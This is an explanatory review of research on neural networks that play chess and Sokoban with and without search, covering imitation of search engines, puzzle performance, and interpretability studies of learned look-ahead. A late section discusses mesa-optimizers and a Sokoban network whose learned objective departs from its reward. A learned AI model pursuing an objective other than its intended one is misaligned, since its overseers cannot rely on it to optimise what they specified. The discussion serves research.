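More lookahead still helped. In 1996 Tesauro and Gregory Galperin tested rollouts, a form of Monte Carlo evaluation in which the program uses its own evaluation to choose moves for both sides. Rollouts improved every player they tested, from a random one to TD-Gammon itself, and in some cases cut the error rate by a factor of five or more. The rollouts needed a parallel supercomputer to run at playing speed.

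## How well can a network without search imitate players who search?

In chess and checkers, no dice limit how far ahead a player can usefully look. A network can still learn from the moves of players who search, or from the scores a search program gives to positions, and then play without searching. The gap between the network and its teacher indicates how much of the search the network failed to learn.

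### Samuel's book moves

Samuel ran an early version of this test with his checkers program. The program learned from about 250,000 positions from master games, whose players had presumably looked ahead before they moved. In 1967, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that he had replaced a formula like Shannon's, which adds up separate features, with "signature tables", which store a value for each combination of a few related features. During training, the program scored the position after each legal move and looked further only when a capture was pending.

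Samuel then checked 895 positions. The program rated the book's move above all others in 38% of them, and exactly one other move scored as high or higher in another 26%. Rawat cites the sum, 64%. Samuel used this figure to estimate how often the program would choose an acceptable move without lookahead, reasoning that a position often has two equally good moves. It therefore doesn't measure how often the program preferred the book's move. Samuel saw closer agreement with the book when the program used lookahead, but he gave no number for it.

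A better function helped. The signature tables ranked about 74% of the alternatives below the book's move, compared with about 63% for the old formula. Samuel expected longer training to widen the difference, but in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he wrote that these hopes "were never realized". Even players below master level found the program's weaknesses and led it into positions that it played very badly.

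### ChessBench

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried something similar in chess on a far larger scale, with Stockfish as the teacher. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, which would have taken about 24 years without parallel processing. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has 15.3 billion labels. Each label is an estimated chance of winning, on a scale where a one-pawn advantage corresponds to about 59%.

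They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the label from a position and a move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction. The largest network has 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers.

Ruoss and colleagues tested these networks in a tournament against other programs and on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds every move of the solution.

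| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
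| Leela Chess Zero, value only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. Memorisation can't explain the transformers' puzzle results, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data.

The largest transformer is 412 Elo below its teacher, so it would score about nine points in a hundred games against it. Leela's value network alone is 440 Elo below Leela with a 400-simulation search. Both gaps are much smaller than the 2,130 Elo between AlphaGo Zero with and without search, although AlphaGo Zero plays Go rather than chess, and 400 simulations is a small search.

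The teacher was also weaker than Stockfish can be, because it spent the same 50 milliseconds on every legal move, however bad. When Stockfish had about the same total time per position (1.5 seconds) and could divide it freely, its rating rose to 2935.

Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling that number added another 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether larger networks would close the gap. They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 4 layers solved 40.5% of a smaller puzzle set, those with 16 layers 81.3%, and those with 32 layers 79.5%. Depth matters, as expected from the argument about serial steps. But with the same number of parameters, a deeper network is also narrower, so the small drop at 32 layers doesn't show that further steps are useless.

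A small network that learned the value of every legal move solved 83.3% of the puzzles, while one that learned only Stockfish's chosen move solved 65.7%. Much of this difference probably comes from the amount of data, because labelling every move gives about 30 examples per position instead of one.

### One evaluation per legal move

The value-network players in this tournament count as searchless here, but they compare the positions after each legal move, which is already minimax to a depth of one ply. Ruoss and colleagues' transformers come close to this. They take the current position and a move as input, so the program never generates the next position, but it still evaluates each move separately. Only the policy players choose a move from a single evaluation.

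Choosing moves by value instead of by policy added 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero. It also raised Leela's puzzle score from 88.6% to 95.9%. Some of this improvement may come from differences in what the two outputs learned, but one ply of lookahead can also correct the policy's errors about what a move does.

Extra evaluations seem to add more strength when they are used in a tree search. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so Leela's value player uses about 30 times as many evaluations as its policy player to gain those 126 points. Going from 30 evaluations to 400 simulations, a 13-fold increase, added 440 points. The value player looks only one ply ahead, giving every move the same effort and stopping before the opponent replies, while Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the likely moves and follows them further.

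### The rating of 2895

In Ruoss and colleagues' best-known result, their largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 playing blitz (a few minutes per player for the whole game) against people on Lichess. This is higher than its teacher's rating of 2711, but the two ratings are on different scales. Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues then set their tournament scale so that the network's tournament rating would also be 2299, so the tournament rating doesn't independently confirm the Lichess one.

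They suggest three reasons for the difference of almost 600 points. People usually resign when they are clearly lost, while programs play on. People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may no longer be comparable. Finally, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

The first reason involves the same problem as the king-and-queen endgame, where a network kept its win without making progress. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, whatever its length, so the network had no way to learn which mate was faster. It sometimes switched between winning plans until the game was drawn or lost. To prevent this, they used Stockfish, a search program, to help finish won games. When the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, they played the one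 Stockfish ranked highest.

Ruoss and colleagues describe their network's online rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this claim goes beyond the evidence and prefer "master". Online ratings run well above ratings from over-the-board games, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where human opponents have hours to look ahead.

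### Learning from Leela's search

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger searchless player using a different teacher, Leela. They trained a 191-million-parameter transformer on games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network learned to predict how the search had divided its visits among the possible moves and who won the game. It represents each square separately, and its design suits the way chess pieces move.

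Monroe and colleagues entered it in a tournament with the ChessBench transformers and kept the largest of those at 2299 as the reference point.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Arithmetic operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Chessformer, by policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, by value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

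The policy player needs one evaluation and about 1/56 as much arithmetic as the ChessBench network, yet it is rated 75 points higher. Each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points.

It is harder to say how much progress the 2466 represents over the 2418 that Ruoss and colleagues measured for Leela's value network, because the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Monroe and colleagues' tournament also included an older, convolutional Leela network, which scored only 2168 by value. Either the two teams tested different Leela networks or they got different results from the same one.

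The tournament also had no player that searched, so it doesn't show how much weaker Chessformer is than its teacher. Meanwhile, Leela with search gained over 100 points when Monroe and colleagues replaced its convolutional network with Chessformer. It then beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's Cup 11.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that training a network to imitate a search prepares it poorly to play without one. The visit counts show which moves the search examined, and the most visited move isn't always best for a player who can't search on the next turn either. The training games also come from a player that searches. A searchless player makes different mistakes, so it reaches positions that were rare in its training games.

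Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems by training Chessformer further, without search at any stage. It played against itself and learned from the results, while a penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network rated highly. After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version was 16.6 points stronger than the original, with a margin of error of 8.3. They warn that even this gain is partly luck, because they picked the best of many versions. The gain is real but tiny compared with the hundreds of points that search added in the ChessBench tournament. Either these two problems account for little of the gap, or solving them takes much more training.

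### Long mates

Forced mates are a useful test because the right answer is certain and the required lookahead has a known length. A mate in five takes nine plies, five by the attacker and four by the defender, so a complete nine-ply search would find every one. Miłosz and colleagues tested Chessformer's policy on 20,000 positions each for mates in one, two, three and four, and on 4,465 mates in five. At every turn, the network had to choose a move that kept the mate available.

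| Length of the forced mate | Solved by Chessformer's policy | Estimated success on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| One move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Two moves | 98.8% | 99% |
| Three moves | 92.6% | 94% |
| Four moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| Five moves | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer mates give the network more chances to go wrong, so some decline would occur even if every move were equally hard. The last column roughly corrects for this. After a correct first move in a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four. If it solves these as often as other mates in four, it must find the first move about 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 77.2% is about 58%. So the decline is due partly to repeated chances for error and partly to harder first moves.

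The network does remarkably well without ever generating a reply. But its accuracy falls steadily as the relevant consequences get further away, while a sufficiently deep search is always right. We can't tell from these figures whether the network is too small or shallow to do better. However, further training raised accuracy on mates in four from 77.2% to about 81%, so the original network had not reached its limit.

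On a larger set of 100,000 puzzles, the original network chose the wrong move in 6,840 of the 231,739 positions where it had to move. In 71% of these errors, the correct move was its second choice, so a search that compared only the network's top two moves would have considered the correct move in most of these positions. The network's mistakes come largely from misordering good candidates, which helps explain why a policy network guides a search so well.

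Further training without search also mostly reordered the candidate moves. It corrected 29% of the errors where the network had ranked the right move second, 11% where it was third, and none where it was sixth or lower.

### Puzzle skill and playing strength

A searchless network can get better at puzzles, which are an easy way to test whether it has learned to calculate, while getting worse at whole games. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of Chessformer on puzzle solutions alone, after removing the test puzzles from the training set. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, and from 60% to 68% on the hardest puzzles, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

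Miłosz and colleagues blame the narrow range of positions in the training data. Every puzzle contains a decisive move, whereas most positions in a game contain none. Training only on puzzles probably biased the network toward decisive-looking moves even in quiet positions, where the right move is a modest improvement.

The ChessBench results show a milder version of this mismatch. Leela's policy and the largest transformer had almost the same rating, but Leela's policy solved 88.6% of the puzzles and the transformer 95.4%. The smallest transformer solved about as many puzzles as Leela's policy but was rated 267 points lower. A puzzle score of 95% or more therefore doesn't show that a network plays nearly as well as a program that searches. In a game, one error in 20 critical positions is often enough to lose to a strong opponent.

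### Unfamiliar positions

A search program applies the rules to any position, while a network depends more on the position resembling its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this dependence with a 270-million-parameter transformer. They trained it to copy Stockfish's chosen moves in ChessBench, after removing every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens.

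The network had learned the rules well enough to apply them to the excluded kinds of position. It chose a legal move in 99.6% of those puzzles, and its few illegal moves all involved pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their own king. It matched Stockfish's top move in 67.7% of them, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it made a legal move 90% of the time but matched Stockfish's top move in only 2% of positions.

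The network then played against five versions of Stockfish, each weakened by adding noise to its search. In standard chess, the network finished third of six and was rated 115 points above the middle version of Stockfish. In Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, it finished fifth and was rated 124 points below that same version. Chess960 has almost the same rules and aim as standard chess, so most of this drop must come from unfamiliar positions.

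The result against people on Lichess was different, with the network rated about 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled starting position hurts both sides. That would fit the results, but the researchers couldn't control who played the network.

Mészáros and colleagues also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network finished last, although it won 107 of its 500 games. This test is less informative about search because the network had learned to play for checkmate, which is impossible for Black in Horde. Search can adapt to a new game only if it is given the rules. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, so the researchers used a version with the rules built in.

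### Predicting a continuation before moving

Some networks produce a sketch of the future before choosing a move, without building a tree. Ye and colleagues' DiffuSearch, described in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), is one. It uses diffusion, a method that starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a meaningful output. The input contains the current position followed by placeholders for upcoming play, up to a default horizon of four. The program then works as follows:

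1. It fills the placeholders with noise and leaves the current position fixed.
2. The network predicts what belongs in all the placeholders at once.
3. The program keeps part of this prediction, and the network tries again with the less noisy version.
4. After 20 rounds, the program plays the first move of the completed continuation.

Each round lets the network revise the first move using its predictions for later ones. The network has only eight layers, but over 20 rounds it runs the equivalent of 160 layers in sequence. This gives it some of the serial computation that a single pass lacks.

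Unlike ordinary lookahead, DiffuSearch predicts later positions instead of working them out from the rules, so an error in the predicted continuation can mislead its choice of move. It also doesn't compare the values of separate branches. Miłosz and colleagues count it among the searchless players because it uses a fixed procedure instead of a tree search. Under the stricter definition used here, it falls between the searchless players and those that search.

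### Predicting human moves

Human players search too, but a network that imitates them has to predict their moves rather than find the best ones. Finding the best move may require searching many plies ahead for one reply that refutes everything else, whereas predicting a person's move depends on what that person is likely to notice. Suppose a sacrifice forces mate in five, but only one in ten players at a certain level finds it. The best prediction for such a player is still the natural-looking alternative, and a program that calculates the sacrifice and predicts it will be wrong nine times out of ten.

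In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues measured how much lookahead helps a network imitate human players. They used Maia, a family of networks trained to predict the moves of Lichess players at particular ratings, to guide a Monte Carlo tree search of 50 simulations. The constant c in AlphaZero's selection rule sets how much weight the network's probabilities get relative to the search's own estimates of which move is best, so a higher c keeps the search closer to the human policy. They ran the same test in Go with a network trained on professional games.

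| Players predicted | Network alone | Best setting with search | Search least tied to the human policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search that stayed close to the human policy predicted moves better than the network alone, and in chess the improvement was larger for stronger players. The best value of c was also lower for stronger players, which let the search depart further from the network's initial prediction. Both results fit the idea that stronger players look further ahead. In every row, search that gave too little weight to the human policy predicted worse than the network alone.

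With some settings, the same small search beat the network alone in over 90% of games and still predicted human moves better. Without search, the strongest Maia network plays hundreds of rating points below the players it imitates. The weakest one plays better than the people it learned from, at least when it always plays the move it rates most likely, because averaging over many players removes their individual blunders. Imitation without search therefore copies players who calculate little well, but falls short with those who calculate more.

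Later networks predicted human moves better, and adding search helped them less. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a 355-million-parameter transformer called Allie on 91 million Lichess blitz games. Allie predicts the next move, the result of the game, and how long a person would think. It predicted 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it, a difference barely larger than the margin of error.

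Allie's search averages 50 simulations per move and runs longer in positions where a person would probably think longer. Search mainly helped Allie match its opponents' strength. Over 7,483 games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, the searching version differed from its opponents' strength by an average of 49 rating points, much less than the versions without search. Against opponents rated 2500, it matched their strength almost exactly. A network can agree with strong players on most moves and still lose to them, because the moves it misses may be the ones that decide the game.

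In 2026, Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3, which uses the Chessformer design, reached 57.1% on the same test positions without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. The improvement over earlier networks was larger for higher-rated players, for whom Jacob and colleagues had found search most useful. Such figures are unlikely to approach 100%, since two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. The test also uses only blitz games, in which people have little time to calculate. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved their predictions more in slower games.

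Maia-3 predicted players' moves better when its input also included previous positions, with gains up to seven positions back. Although the best move in chess hardly ever depends on how the position arose, a person's next move often does, because earlier moves reveal a plan that the person is likely to continue even if a better move is available.

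## Do networks learn to look ahead inside a single pass?

A chess network that plays without search can often find the first move of a long forced mate, although it never generates a later position. It might recognise a familiar pattern, or it might work out some of the later moves internally. Either process could produce the same move, so researchers have examined activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They have good evidence that one strong chess network represents future moves in some difficult positions, and weaker evidence that it compares alternatives. Planning is easier to find in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

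### Patterns, lines and search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White gives up a knight on g6. Black can only take it with a pawn, and White's rook then mates on h4. A network could find the knight move in at least three ways.

A network could recognise a multi-move pattern. Training might teach it that a particular sacrifice tends to work when the enemy king is in the corner and a rook can reach the edge of the board. It would also have to learn the exceptions, such as positions where a black bishop can block the rook's check.

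The network could also represent one future line, in which the rook reaches h4, and use the consequences to judge the knight move. Or it could do this for several candidate moves and choose the one with the best outcome, which would be an internal search.

All three methods need information about h4, so damaging that information should hurt the network whichever method it uses. A better test would remove every example of the blocking bishop from the training games. A network that had only learned the pattern would still play the sacrifice when a bishop could block. A network that looked ahead could combine what it had learned about bishops and about the mate, and reject the move. But this test requires control over training, and the studies of chess networks below mostly start from networks that are already trained.

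Internal search should also be detectable in positions with two winning lines. Blocking one line inside the network should make it switch to the other, and blocking both should lower its estimate of the position.

There is no sharp boundary between recognizing patterns and looking ahead. A pattern can cover one arrangement of pieces or thousands, and a sufficiently general one starts to resemble a procedure for looking ahead.

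### Opening up Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero without its usual tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and dropped those that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also dropped the puzzles that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

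Their main method, activation patching, measures how much the network depends on the information at one place:

1. Change the puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela prefers a different move but the weaker network's output hardly changes.
2. Run Leela on the changed position and save its activations.
3. Run Leela on the original puzzle, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
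4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

The square where the player's next move will land, such as h4 in the example, was unusually important in the middle layers. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect from any other square, excluding the square they had changed and the one where the first move lands. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

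They then looked for how this information travels between squares. Each attention head has a grid of 4,096 numbers that set how much every square reads from every other. In head L12H12, the square of the immediate move often reads from the square of the later one. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

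Jenner and colleagues also found heads that follow how particular pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the later move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Across puzzles with lines of more than three plies, blocking the heads for the piece making the later move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

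Finally, they trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. Given the square of the first move, the probe identified the square of the player's next move 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights, so the high accuracy didn't come from the probe alone.

A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. Patching and ablation (setting parts of the network to zero) show that the network uses something, but researchers still have to interpret what that is. The two kinds of evidence support each other here, and I doubt that a list of simple one-move rules could explain both.

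Jenner said in a podcast interview, however, that some puzzles showed no effect (Filan 2024, *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*). He also had no experiment in which adding a probe's direction to the activations made Leela choose a different planned move. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles.

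### Longer lines and competing moves

The published experiments by Jenner and colleagues follow one line of play, so they can't establish that Leela compares lines. Jenner told Filan about an informal test on a few positions with two ways to force mate. Blocking one left Leela's evaluation high, while blocking both made it drop. Internal search should produce this result, but the team never tested it systematically.

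*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about evenly between two good first moves. Patching the square of the later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. Leela's choice between two moves therefore depends partly on what could follow each.

Cruz also looked for moves deeper in the line. A probe found some information about the seventh ply, the player's fourth move, but with low accuracy. L12H12 helped carry information from the fifth and seventh plies as well as the third. It responded to similar arrangements of squares whether they came early or late in the line, which suggests a mechanism that the network can reuse.

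L12H12 mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and in some other types of puzzle no single head mattered much. The opponent's replies were hard to detect by patching when they landed on squares that no other move in the line used, although probes found information about them. Minimax gives the opponent's best reply as much importance as the player's own move, so this gap is odd if Leela does something similar. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

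In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of BT4, a newer Leela network, into features that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the two moves that BT4 rated highest, they listed the 100 features that most influenced it. On average, only 7% of the features in the combined set appeared on both lists, and the share was less than 2% when BT4 rated one move much higher than the other.

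BT4 evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel, but the separate features it uses for different moves don't necessarily represent what would happen after each one. The network calculates each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends, and that design alone would encourage it to use different features for different moves.

One of their examples is hard to reconcile with reliable lookahead. White can give mate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. A one-ply search would find this move with or without White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the mate. Yet BT4 gave the move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred another. When the researchers removed the g2 pawn, the probability rose to 91.7%. Setting the feature that detects this pawn to zero had almost the same effect.

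### The case for pattern recognition

p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that recognising multi-move patterns could explain everything Jenner and colleagues had found. A network that had memorised the knight sacrifice would still have to check h4, and patching h4 would still disrupt it.

To test this, p.b. gave Leela 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. Composers design such problems to be surprising, so they differ from the positions in Leela's training games. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. If it had found these moves by working out the win, its value output should have shown a nearly certain win for White. But it gave White about a 40% chance of winning in the mates it solved and 30% in those it missed, whatever the length of the mate.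 In the problems it solved with White far behind in material, the average estimate fell to about zero.

Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what a limited search would produce. Composers of short mates may need to make the first move more surprising, which would explain the trend. Chessformer did worse on longer mates, on test positions that weren't chosen to be surprising.

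This is good evidence that Leela often finds a winning move without working out the win. It is weaker evidence about the positions that Jenner and colleagues selected. Composed problems may be so hard that many of Leela's correct answers are natural-looking guesses, whereas Jenner and colleagues had removed puzzles that a weaker network could guess. p.b. accepts that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and lookahead occasionally helps. Jenner and colleagues never claimed that Leela looks ahead in every position.

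Chess networks contain patterns and rules of thumb. Monroe and colleagues found features in Maia-3 that respond to forks and pins on particular squares. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites earlier work which found that one attention head in a small version of Maia-3 suppresses aimless knight moves.

Patching also needs careful controls. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) describes a direction in the activations of the largest ChessBench transformer that tracks pinned pieces. Changing the activations along this direction changed the network's predictions, but control tests, including one with a placebo direction, made it less clear what the change meant for the network's play.

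### Solutions that later layers override

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) found that when Leela's network misses a tactic without search, the reason is often something other than a failure to look far enough ahead.

A method called the logit lens converts the activations after an intermediate layer into move probabilities, as if the later layers added nothing. This gives a move choice for every layer. In a tournament among players that each used one layer's choices, strength rose slowly to 1117 Elo at the twelfth of the 15 layers, then jumped to 2268 over the last three.

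In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output favored a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68%, Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet move.

One of the 15 layers could have the right answer by luck, so the team repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the later move was again unusually important, and the same attention entry in L12H12 carried information from it. Probes identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward layer, which processes each square separately, must have displaced it.

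Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most positions but not in puzzles. They tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations, in this case just before the last layer. This reduced the weight Leela gave to reducing the opponent's threats. With the change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it newly solved 519 and no longer solved 129.

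Steering also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved without it, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so any change that makes Leela play them more readily should help. But steering in random directions helped much less, and the lookahead experiments don't depend on steering.

The tree search that produces Leela's training targets put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move in forgotten puzzles, so the training method was not at fault either. The network had probably never encountered such positions in training and applied a heuristic that usually works.

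One ply of explicit lookahead using Leela's own value output could have corrected most of these errors. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible.

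Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban from rewards alone, with no search procedure and no model of the rules. The network runs its three main layers three times before each action, for nine sequential steps. It also keeps its activations from one turn to the next, so it can continue an earlier computation. It solved 99% of test levels, compared with 96% for a large feed-forward network and 84% for an agent with a built-in way to simulate future moves.

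Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, including whether extra computation improved play. When the network received the starting position ten times before it had to move, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. We would expect a planner to play better with more time, but this result doesn't show how the network uses the extra time.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of this design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, the routes steadily became more accurate at predicting what it did later.

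They could also change the network's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the activations to remove the short route from the plan and start the long one. With changes to the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size produced the long route in 27.8% of walking trials and 4.1% of box-pushing trials. The evidence from Sokoban is stronger mainly because Jenner had no equivalent result for Leela.

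In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it commits to pushing a box.

A follow-up, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explains much of the mechanism. For each direction, the network has several maps of the board. A high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network builds its plan as follows:

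1. It marks the first steps of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another path can form.
4. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

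When a level had two equally good paths, the network soon settled on one. After the researchers cut the connections that let the paths suppress each other, both stayed active. The network therefore generates alternatives, discards those that fail and selects among the rest, which I would call internal search. However, it searches for routes on a grid, and nothing in it would help with chess.

### Does training favour internal search?

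Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) that training may favour networks that search internally. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that itself searches for actions that score well on some objective. They reasoned that training tends to find simple solutions, and that search is a very compact solution. The rules of chess and the minimax procedure fit on a page, while Shannon's dictionary of correct moves would be too large to build. A compact procedure also leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary, so more parameter settings produce the same behaviour and training is more likely to find one of them.

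The main objection is that a short program can take a very long time to run. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than computing does. A network, however, has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory in each pass, and it is trained to play as well as possible within those limits. Computation used for search can't also be used to judge the current position better. A full four-ply search in chess covers about 1.5 million positions, and Leela has 15 layers to choose a move. On this view, gradient descent (the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training) should produce a large collection of rules of thumb with little or no search.

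Leela fits the objection better than it fits the original argument. Its lookahead is narrow, it favours certain kinds of tactics, and later layers can override it. Search also isn't compact in a network like this, because each layer has its own parameters. A network that follows a rook through several future moves may have to learn how rooks move again in several layers. The 29 rook heads that Jenner and colleagues found are spread fairly evenly through the layers.

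The Sokoban network reuses the same parameters on every repetition, so it can build a whole plan with a single rule for extending a path. The compactness argument should apply better to this network, which is also where researchers have found the clearest search. But reuse doesn't seem to be necessary. Guez and colleagues got similar final results from nine separate layers without repetition, although early training was slower, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feed-forward Sokoban network too. The game may matter more, because a Sokoban plan breaks down into local steps that a network can extend in parallel, whereas in chess an opponent interferes with the plan.

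Leela trained on the results of tree searches, so some of its lookahead may come from imitating those searches. But the Sokoban network learned to search from rewards alone. This shows that gradient descent can produce internal search, though a handful of networks in one puzzle game is too little evidence to estimate how often it does.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimizer, with a learned objective that differs slightly from its reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, but the values on the network's maps don't reflect path length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path connects a box to its target sooner and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

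## Does planning learn more from little data?

The Sokoban network had to learn to plan from rewards alone. A program with planning built in starts with the assumption that a position's value follows from the rules for how positions change. Researchers call such an assumption an inductive bias, because it makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. If the assumption is right, the learner needs less experience, since each rule it learns applies to many positions.

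Data efficiency matters little in chess or Go, where a program has the rules and can play against itself as often as its hardware allows. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts AlphaZero's training at 21 million games, which would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day. Data are scarce when a learner doesn't know the rules and each attempt takes time or money, as with a physical robot.

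### A ten-by-ten grid

A player on a grid of 100 cells can step up, down, left or right, and wants to reach a goal cell in as few steps as possible. A model-based learner records where each move leads, which takes 400 facts. A model-free learner can instead record how far each cell is from the goal and always step to the neighbour with the smallest distance.

| What the learner stores | One goal | All 100 goals |
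|---|---|---|
| Where each move leads | 400 | 400 |
| The distance from each cell | 100 | 10,000 |
| The distance after each move | 400 | 40,000 |

The last row is for a learner that doesn't know which cell a move leads to. It can't compare neighbouring cells, so it needs a separate number for every move.

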